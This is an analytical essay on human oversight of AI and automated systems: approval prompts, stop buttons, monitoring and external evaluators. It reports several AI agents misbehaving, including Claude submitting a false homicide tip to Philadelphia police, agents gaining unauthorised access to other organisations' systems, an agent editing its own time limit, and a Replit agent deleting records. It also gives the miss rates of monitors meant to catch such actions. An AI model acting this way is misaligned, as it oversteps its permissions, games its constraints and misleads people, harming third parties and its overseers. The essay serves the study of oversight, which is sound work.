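The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. But it also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had removed a second operator from its test cars, which gave the remaining one more to do and left no one to notice if she stopped watching. Its cameras could have shown managers whether operators followed the rules, but managers rarely checked.

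After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The braking change is especially important because it can work in the last second, when a human overseer is too slow to help.

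### What the draft European standard covers

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on human oversight that deals with several of these problems. DIN, the German standards institute, published an English version of the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, but the contents list is free.

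The contents list that DIN provides divides oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review
- alert-triggered intervention
- continuous monitoring.

These categories are useful because they depend on different parts of the time budget. Retrospective review can be slow, but it comes too late to stop the decision under review from taking effect. Alert-triggered intervention works only if the alert leaves enough time to act, and in Tempe it didn't. An overseer who monitors continuously doesn't have to wait for an alert, but she has to stay attentive.

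The draft's separate section on intervention functions has headings for disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition", which closely follow Article 14(4)(d) and (e). It has no heading for holding an output or setting limits in advance, but the part on remote biometric identification includes "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which sounds like a hold. The same protection would make sense in other areas where a decision takes effect quickly and is hard to undo.

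The draft deals with time under risk management, with separate clauses on the "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict", and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The standards bodies treat these as problems a provider has to plan for. But the contents list gives no minimum review time, and its headings don't show what a provider must do when people are too slow.

A provider of emergency braking could reasonably rely on the infeasibility clause. A benefits provider would have a weaker case if it argued that nobody can read 400 files in a day, because nothing about housing support requires the software to act that quickly. The provider could add a hold or issue fewer suspensions, so the difficulty comes from how the office has chosen to use the system. A good standard would distinguish such cases from those in which delay itself would be dangerous.

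The part of the standard on logging came out first. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, is dated May 2026. In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, had still described a single forthcoming standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. For a little over two months, providers who wanted to prepare had a draft on recording what a system did, but no draft on letting people change it. This order of publication doesn't prove that the standards bodies care more about logs, which may be easier to specify.

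Both drafts may still change, and the logging draft carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in this work. This would be valuable because choices such as a minimum reaction time affect people like the family in the example, who are unlikely to follow a technical committee's work.

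### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence?

Even a fast and well-built control needs someone who knows they are allowed to use it. Perez argues that a stop button is only part of an arrangement for stopping a system. The law also has to settle who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. Perez focuses mainly on AI agents, which may resist a stop, but an office with a simple scoring system has to answer the same questions.

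His study examined about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies independently classified each incident using rules he had set in advance. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. We can't infer from this how often stops fail in general, because incidents that somebody prevented in time are less likely to appear in a database of harm.

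In cases where a stop could have been possible, vehicles and robots mostly lacked a technical way to be stopped. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. The benefits software is in the same group as the risk scores, so the office should check who has authority to intervene as carefully as it checks the technical controls.

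Existing rules give little guidance on stopping an AI system. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other documents on AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. He says the AI Act goes further than US law but doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

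Letting everyone stop a system may not make it safe if stopping it is nobody's particular job. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in which a man fell on an escalator and his shirt caught in it and tightened around his throat. Passengers went past him for more than twenty minutes, and although all of them were allowed to press the marked red stop button, none did. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

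The same thing can happen among coworkers. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring process and, by writing down who did what, found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. They count coordination as part of an overseer's ability to act. An office should therefore name one person who must act on each kind of problem, and a deputy to act when that person is away.

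An overseer should need more evidence for interventions that would do more harm if mistaken. If the officer wrongly puts one suspension on hold, the office may lose a few days of housing support paid to one family. A reasonable doubt should therefore be enough for her to hold a suspension for a few days without asking a manager. Halting the software for the whole city could delay thousands of decisions, so the office might leave that to a senior manager and require signs of a wider fault. A team leader could have the intermediate power to switch off the shared-address rule after officers had confirmed, for example, three wrong suspensions in divided buildings.

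The office can make these distinctions only if the software lets it stop one rule without stopping everything. Perez describes a much larger case. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company also disputed the evidence, arguing that the security weakness behind the order was narrow and already known. It restored access in stages after training a new filter against the weakness.

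Stopping more of a system than necessary affects more people, so managers are reluctant to order the stop and eager to end it. If the team leader in the benefits office could stop the address rule only by halting all the software, she might wait for a tenth wrong suspension, or restart the system on Monday because the queue had grown. The office should decide in advance what must happen before a restart. For the address rule, it could require the provider to make the software check the property register, and an officer to confirm that claims from divided buildings then go through.

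## Do approval prompts and stop buttons give people control of AI agents?

Approval prompts and stop buttons give people control of an AI agent only if they notice a harmful action before it takes effect, and recent data suggest they usually don't. People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Fixed limits, reversible actions and automatic blocks can handle many of the small steps, which leaves people time to consider the few that matter most.

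### Many small actions instead of one output

A system that scores benefit claims produces one output per case, which an overseer can accept or override. An AI agent instead receives a goal, plans how to reach it and acts through tool calls, which instruct other software to open a page, run a command or change a record. The person who sets the goal leaves many decisions to the agent and may see only the result.

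Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring software with an agent and asks it to clear up duplicate claims. The agent finds two households at one address, merges their records, recalculates their joint income, stops one of the payments and sends both families a letter. A case officer who saw the merger on its own would probably take it for routine tidying. Stopping the payment is obviously serious, but by then her screen would show a single household with two claims, so that step would look right too.

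Small error rates also add up over many steps. If the agent takes 25 steps on each claim and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, about 22 per cent of claims will contain at least one mistake. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, so the true figure could be quite different.

Some of these mistakes are hard to undo. The office can split the merged record again, but it can't unsend the letters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In each case, Anthropic thinks the model was trying to help and took more initiative than the user intended.

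### Observations from a biology laboratory

An agent's output can look right even when the agent has done the work wrongly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

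One task used recordings of fruit flies while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Its figures fell within the permitted margin, so they would have passed a check of the output alone. When the researchers looked at its method, they found it had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

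Another risk came from Python numbering the first item in a list zero while MATLAB numbers it one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame, even though the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. An approval prompt for "save results" wouldn't help a scientist notice either mistake.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight of an agent has four components:

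- knowledge of what the system can and can't do
- observation of its actions
- control over its behaviour, for example through limits on the tools it may use
- timely intervention when something goes wrong.

Intervention depends on the other three. Builders of the agent systems studied mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes ways to control the agent, but did less to help users understand it. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. The user of such an agent can intervene but may not know what is wrong, unlike the case officer with the comment box, who knew what was wrong but couldn't change it.

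When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control". It said that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions, and that users can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task. Passi and Singh argue that this promise makes the user responsible for preventing harm. They object that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

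The claim that approval prompts and stop buttons give people control is more convincing for short tasks than for long ones. Someone who asks an agent to order groceries can look at the basket before paying. Following several agents that work together is much harder. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are furthest apart from east to west. A user who wanted to check their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

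The laboratory's findings are good evidence that a correct result can hide a bad method. They are weaker evidence about stop buttons, because the team ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined the results and logs afterwards instead of watching them work. The team members were also specialists whose job was to find faults, and most users would have less time and knowledge.

### How often do people say no?

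Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve almost all of its permission prompts. Anthropic first put the share at 93 per cent, then at 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. High approval rates, like low override rates, don't prove that anyone was careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, so the right response was to refuse. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. People blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

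An automatic check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed, so using both on every command would have blocked 943, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more out of an agent that doesn't keep interrupting them. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own code. A programmer whose company's database was at risk might have read more carefully. But the artificial setting probably doesn't fully explain the decline over a session, which fits older research on how people stop checking a system that is usually right.

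Data from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

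According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off approval prompts by bypassing permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. An organisation that relies on approval prompts should therefore find out whether its staff still see them.

People who approve nearly every command are willing to disagree when an agent gives them something substantial to consider. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. Some rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a preference for another design rather than a mistake in the plan.

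### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users tend to let the agent work and step in when they want to change something. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its programming interface. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

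Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it than users who have turned off the prompts and can only watch and step in. The rise in interruptions therefore suggests that at least some experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. The Decoder, a technology news site, plays down the rise, stressing that these users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubles, from five to nine per cent of turns, but about ten out of eleven turns still run without an interruption.

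This is a sensible way to supervise, because it saves attention for moments when the user has a reason to act. The study doesn't show that it works better, though, because a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes they prevented. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caution that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences.

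How well interruption works also depends on the length of the task. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, the median turn lasts 45 seconds, which is short enough for a user to watch. The longest 0.1 per cent last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. Programmers also have software that keeps earlier versions of their files, so stopping an agent a minute late often does no harm. In the benefits office, the agent could send both letters in that minute.

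Stopping an agent halfway can create new problems. If the officer pressed stop after the agent had merged the two households but before it had recalculated their income, the record would match neither family's circumstances. She would need a list of the agent's changes and a way to undo them. The office might also have to revoke the agent's passwords so that another process couldn't continue the job. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order it to repeat the work.

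*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarizes the study and its recommendation that policymakers focus on enabling people to intervene rather than imposing rigid controls. The testers' results support this recommendation as an argument against requiring people to approve every action, but not as a case for relying on interruption alone, because an agent may also run when nobody is there to interrupt it.

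### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police website an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. Claude wrote in the site's form that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the site contained no description of a perpetrator.

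Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed Claude beforehand not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions covered several ways an agent could cause harm on a website, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, which could also cause harm.

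The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company notified the police, says that this and the other cases it describes had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, that was partly luck, because the tip didn't reach detectives only because it was marked as spam, which Anthropic had no control over. If it had reached them, they could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

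Anthropic's record of the test couldn't prevent any of this, because nobody read the relevant part in time. It was still useful because it let the company tell the police which submission was false and find a gap in the instructions that could have caused more false reports. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that most of the cases were found in a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other tests with possible internet access.

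During the review, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The company says these tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but they also have to work on new cases. Rijo also points out that the report doesn't say how many incidents there were or what share of test runs they made up, so we can't tell from the Philadelphia case how often agents do this.

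Records are also less useful when there are too many to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

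The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those, and working 2,000 hours a year, would have needed more than 75 years. At this scale, a log is useful only if software can find the few entries that a person needs to see, and it may find them months after the harm occurred.

### What could replace constant approval?

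Four other controls reduce how many decisions people have to make while an agent works. The Philadelphia tip shows how they differ from one another and from approving every step.

| Control | What it could have done about the tip | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Stopped it, if somebody had been there to read the prompt | People approve out of habit |
| Limits set in advance | Stopped it, if the limits had covered forms | The limits have a gap, or the agent can get past them |
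| Reversible actions | Very little, because the police already had the tip | Nobody notices the mistake, or its effects have spread |
| Automatic halt | Stopped it, if the software had recognised a sensitive form | The software misjudges the action |
| Approval of consequential steps | Held the form until a person had read it | Someone has classified the step as harmless |

Limits work best when the agent has no means of breaking them. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes an entrepreneur who put his most important constraints in capital letters when using a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives. If its account had lacked permission to delete records, it couldn't have done this, however the instructions were worded.

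Even a limit written into software may fail if the agent can rewrite that software. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster. The benefits office should therefore set its agent's permissions in a system that the agent can't change.

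Strict limits also prevent useful work. Anthropic describes a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can't reach anything important, as safe but demanding to maintain. Someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. In the Philadelphia test, a ban on all forms would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped Claude from using a search box.

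When an agent's actions are reversible, somebody can correct its mistakes later. In auto mode, Claude Code may edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers can review the changes and restore the old version. The benefits office could similarly have its agent prepare mergers as drafts that take effect overnight, so that an officer could undo a wrong merger before it affected a payment. But the draft would protect the family only if the officer looked at it that day, and a reversible change can quickly lead to an irreversible one, such as sending a letter.

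Automatic halts can stop a dangerous action even when no one is paying attention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Auto mode blocks the action without ending the task, so Claude can look for a safer way to do the job. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

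Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of the company's own agents from shutting down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of chips. A person approving prompts in the middle of a long session might well have approved those actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, however, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

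In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hadn't agreed to overwrite the code's history. Similarly, a benefits manager who said "clear up the duplicates" wouldn't have agreed to stop anyone's rent money. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and whoever runs such a system has to make sure the review is careful.

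That is easier if the agent asks for approval only before consequential steps. Suppose the benefits agent takes 25 steps on each of 400 claims a week and proposes suspending every claim. If it asked the officer to approve every step, she would face 10,000 prompts in a 35-hour week, or one every 12.6 seconds. If it asked only about the suspensions, she would have just over five minutes for each.

The office would still have to decide which steps are consequential, and it probably wouldn't include the merger of the two households. The prompt for the suspension therefore has to show mistakes from earlier steps. The biology laboratory had a simple check of this kind for a task on how flies walk. A fly's left and right front legs move alternately, so the lead researcher plotted both on one graph. If the two lines didn't alternate, he could tell without reading the agent's log that something had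 gone wrong earlier.

Passi and Singh call this actionable transparency, meaning the user sees the few signs that would reveal a failure while there is still time to act. The case officer's prompt could show the two household records as they were before the merger, next to the property register's entry for their building. She could then see that the building has two flats, refuse the suspension and tell the agent to separate the records.

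## When is it useful to look without being able to act?

Looking without being able to act is useful when the observer's findings reach someone who can act on them and has to reply. The case officer's comment about the two flats didn't help the family because no colleague had to read it. If it had reached someone who could act on it, it could have got the family a back payment or led the provider to change the address rule, even after Friday.

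### What records let other people do

If the family appeals, its lawyer can use the officer's comment to show that the office had the facts before Friday and stopped the money anyway. Without the log, the office could say that nobody knew about the second flat. Courts and journalists need records for the same reason. ProPublica's reporting on Cigna relied on internal documents, and Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it had so little evidence of its reviews.

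Outsiders can also expose faults that the people running a system have missed or tolerated. EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, a chatbot that Britain's National Health Service offered to patients. In 2018 the healthcare regulator raised concerns that the chatbot failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. In 2020 the BBC programme Newsnight found that it couldn't consistently identify critical symptoms, so two years of outside attention apparently hadn't solved the problem.

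Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and often sent them debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices and could have stopped wrong ones. It took investigators from outside the process to establish that many staff processed notices without a proper check, because performance targets rewarded the number they issued.

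### Keeping observers separate from decision-makers

People who don't make the decisions have less to lose by finding faults in them. An officer who approves suspensions all week has some interest in believing they were sound, which could bias her estimate of how many were wrong. A reviewer who never decides claims can give a more honest estimate. But if the office let that reviewer lift suspensions, she would soon have her own decisions to defend, and someone else would need to check them.

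This is a good reason to keep the two jobs separate, but it doesn't excuse an office for filling only one of them. In the original benefits office, the officer was completely independent of the decision because she had no influence on it, and the family still lost its rent money.

### Reviewing a sample

Where there are too many decisions to check, as in welfare, a reviewer can read a sample of them afterwards. EDPS accepts that this is practical but warns that the decisions have already taken effect, so any harm may already have happened. It adds that people whose cases aren't sampled may suffer unnoticed errors, especially if the system does worse for their group, and they have no immediate way to get redress. Those errors can also hide a wider failure and delay its repair.

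Suppose four of the week's 400 suspensions are wrong and a reviewer reads 40 at random. She has about a one in three chance of seeing any wrong suspension that week, and a nine in ten chance of missing this family's. Over ten such weeks she would expect to see four wrong suspensions, and the chance of seeing none falls below 2 per cent. Her sample therefore does little to protect one family, but it is a fairly good way to discover that the software makes mistakes.

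EDPS recommends choosing samples that represent different groups, and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For example, if 20 of the 400 suspensions involved shared addresses and three of the four errors were among them, a reviewer who read all 20, plus 20 others at random, would find about three errors a week instead of one every two or three weeks. But she would first have to know that shared addresses were a problem, so the office should always keep part of the sample random.

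The EDPS also wants organisations to be open about how they sample, and to use the findings to update the system and train staff. Without those updates, sampling would give the office a more accurate count of the families it was failing but wouldn't reduce the number.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to let outsiders observe from the inside. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it. The evaluators then share evidence and conclusions with the public.

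EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports for InternetUA that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is still using the model internally. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model alone.

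OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

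Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The table compares three of these arrangements with bank supervision in the United States.

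| Observer | What they may see | What they may publish | What they can do if the company disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Their own assessments; Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in set categories | Say publicly whether a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, with confidential details redacted; claims from staff conversations only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can prove them independently | Say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something |
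| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions | Appeal to executives and a board committee, and report refused requests |
| US bank examiners | The bank's records and operations | Very little, because examination reports are generally confidential | Ask their agency to issue a binding order |

A US banking agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. Its examiners tell the public little about any one bank because the agency can act on their findings itself. METR, by contrast, can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic's risks but depends on others to address them.

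### What METR's access has achieved so far

METR's access to a private report has already let it tell the public something people could hardly have learned otherwise. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but readers would probably have found it more reassuring than the private one.

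In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is respectable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk METR was studying. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. But for this assessment Anthropic could redact any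 non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October.

The assessment worried people in the field, and some called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Visibility had an effect here, but whether it leads to anything depends on legislators who have no duty to respond to METR.

OpenAI's evaluators may find it harder to see what they need. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any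 substantive conversation. Evaluators could therefore miss a problem staff complain about every day. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Should evaluators have more power?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its arrangement, but the point about authority still seems right. The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners for reaching conclusions it dislikes.

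The point about closeness is harder to judge. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It says it takes no funding from those companies, although it makes significant use of free access to their models. Such ties would matter less if METR could publish all its evidence, because readers could then judge the argument without trusting the people making it.

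Binding powers might also be premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support the talk of "auditing" AI companies. Companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to make their evidence public so people can work out what the standards should be. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a written requirement, but nobody could yet write an equally clear rule for most of what METR examines.

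This is a strong argument for visibility, and a good reason not to give an evaluator detailed control over how a company trains its models. It is a weaker argument against a simple power to delay a release. Reasonable doubt is enough to justify a two-week pause while others look into a worrying result, even if the science is not yet mature.

### The exam advisers whom nobody had to follow

In 2020, after the pandemic stopped pupils in England from sitting exams, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise their grades. EDPS reports that about 40 per cent of results were lower than teachers had predicted, and that pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered disproportionately. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but it could not change how the algorithm was used. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and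 limited engagement.

EDPS doesn't describe what the group advised. If its members had approved of the algorithm, giving them more power would have made no difference. But Ofqual was free to ignore even excellent advice. Advisers who can't decide anything can at least warn the public, as METR did, so a non-disclosure agreement is especially damaging in their case.

The government dropped the algorithm's grades within days of the A-level results, after a public outcry. The pupils had no formal power either, but they could see their own grades and complain loudly to ministers, who could change them. Some pupils lost university places before the reversal, so even this very effective kind of visibility didn't prevent all the harm.

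### Distrust and relationships

Laux's answer to unreliable overseers is what he calls institutionalised distrust. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that institutions earn trust by preparing for error and self-interest instead of assuming good intentions. EDPS summarises his six principles:

- Organisations justify in a detailed report why they need the system.
- Overseers serve limited terms or rotate.
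- Several people or bodies take part in oversight decisions.
- Each body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge the oversight in court.
- Organisations disclose how oversight works, how well it performed in tests, and whether it is genuine or only symbolic.

Published justifications and test results would have given Ofqual's critics more information before results day. But a regulator can publish a report and then ignore every objection to it. The principle about courts is the most important of the six for observers who have no power themselves, because it is the only one that offers a way to compel an answer.

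Distrust also has drawbacks. If the benefits office had moved its case officers every year to keep them impartial, it would have lost the one person who remembered that the landlord had split the building. Rotation makes more sense for the reviewers who sample decisions than for officers whose local knowledge catches mistakes.

Banks starts from relationships rather than safeguards. She says developers should study how professionals work, and professionals can help by correcting datasets, designing ways to monitor models and contributing their expertise. An officer who can't lift a suspension could still explain to a developer how landlords divide buildings. The developer might then add a field for the number of flats, which could spare hundreds of later claimants the same suspension.

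It might also lead to nothing, because even a sympathetic developer may have a lot of other work. Banks cites a study which found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and that users preferred the models that did this. An officer who took her doubts to a chatbot could feel that somebody had listened even though the suspension was still in place.

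### Who has to answer, and by when?

Visibility helps reliably when a named party with the power to act must receive the finding and respond by a set time. The benefits office could fail to meet any of these conditions. If it told officers to send comments to "management", two managers might each leave them to the other. If the comments went to a colleague with read-only access, she could only agree that the suspension was wrong. If they went to a team leader who could act but had no duty to read them, they could sit in the log as before. If she had to reply but had five working days to do so, the rent would be late.

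The team leader can respond without agreeing. She may have good reasons to keep a suspension, but she should have to record them so that the family can challenge them on appeal.

Observers sometimes succeed without any of this, as the journalists and the pupils did. But they needed leaked documents, a story that editors wanted, or thousands of angry people with the same complaint, and one family with a missed payment is unlikely to have any of these.

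OpenAI's agreement with Transluce comes close to meeting the condition. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings, and OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the published terms don't require the committee to reply or set a date. This matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish results about those, so if the committee stayed silent, the public would never know there had been anything to answer. A written reply within 30 days would be a small burden on the company.

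The benefits office would need two deadlines. A reviewer's monthly sample could go to the manager responsible for the software, who would have two weeks to get a faulty rule changed or explain why not. The team leader would have to answer an officer's comment on a single suspension before the payment file goes to the bank at noon on Thursday. If no answer came by then, the family's payment would go out as usual, which would encourage the team leader to read the comments.

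## How can an auditor test whether oversight works?

An auditor can test oversight by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the overseers correct in time. Laws that mandate oversight rarely require such a test. Green studied 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by approach into groups of 20, 14 and 7. Some policies restrict decisions that machines make alone, some stress that officials are free to depart from a machine's advice, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement.

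Green argues that these policies have two flaws. Evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require, and as a result the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. Suppose residents object that the benefits software suspends valid claims. If the office replies that a case officer checks every suspension, the objection becomes much less persuasive, even though nobody has measured how many errors she catches. A requirement that people can't fulfil may therefore be worse than no requirement, because without it the office would have to defend the software itself.

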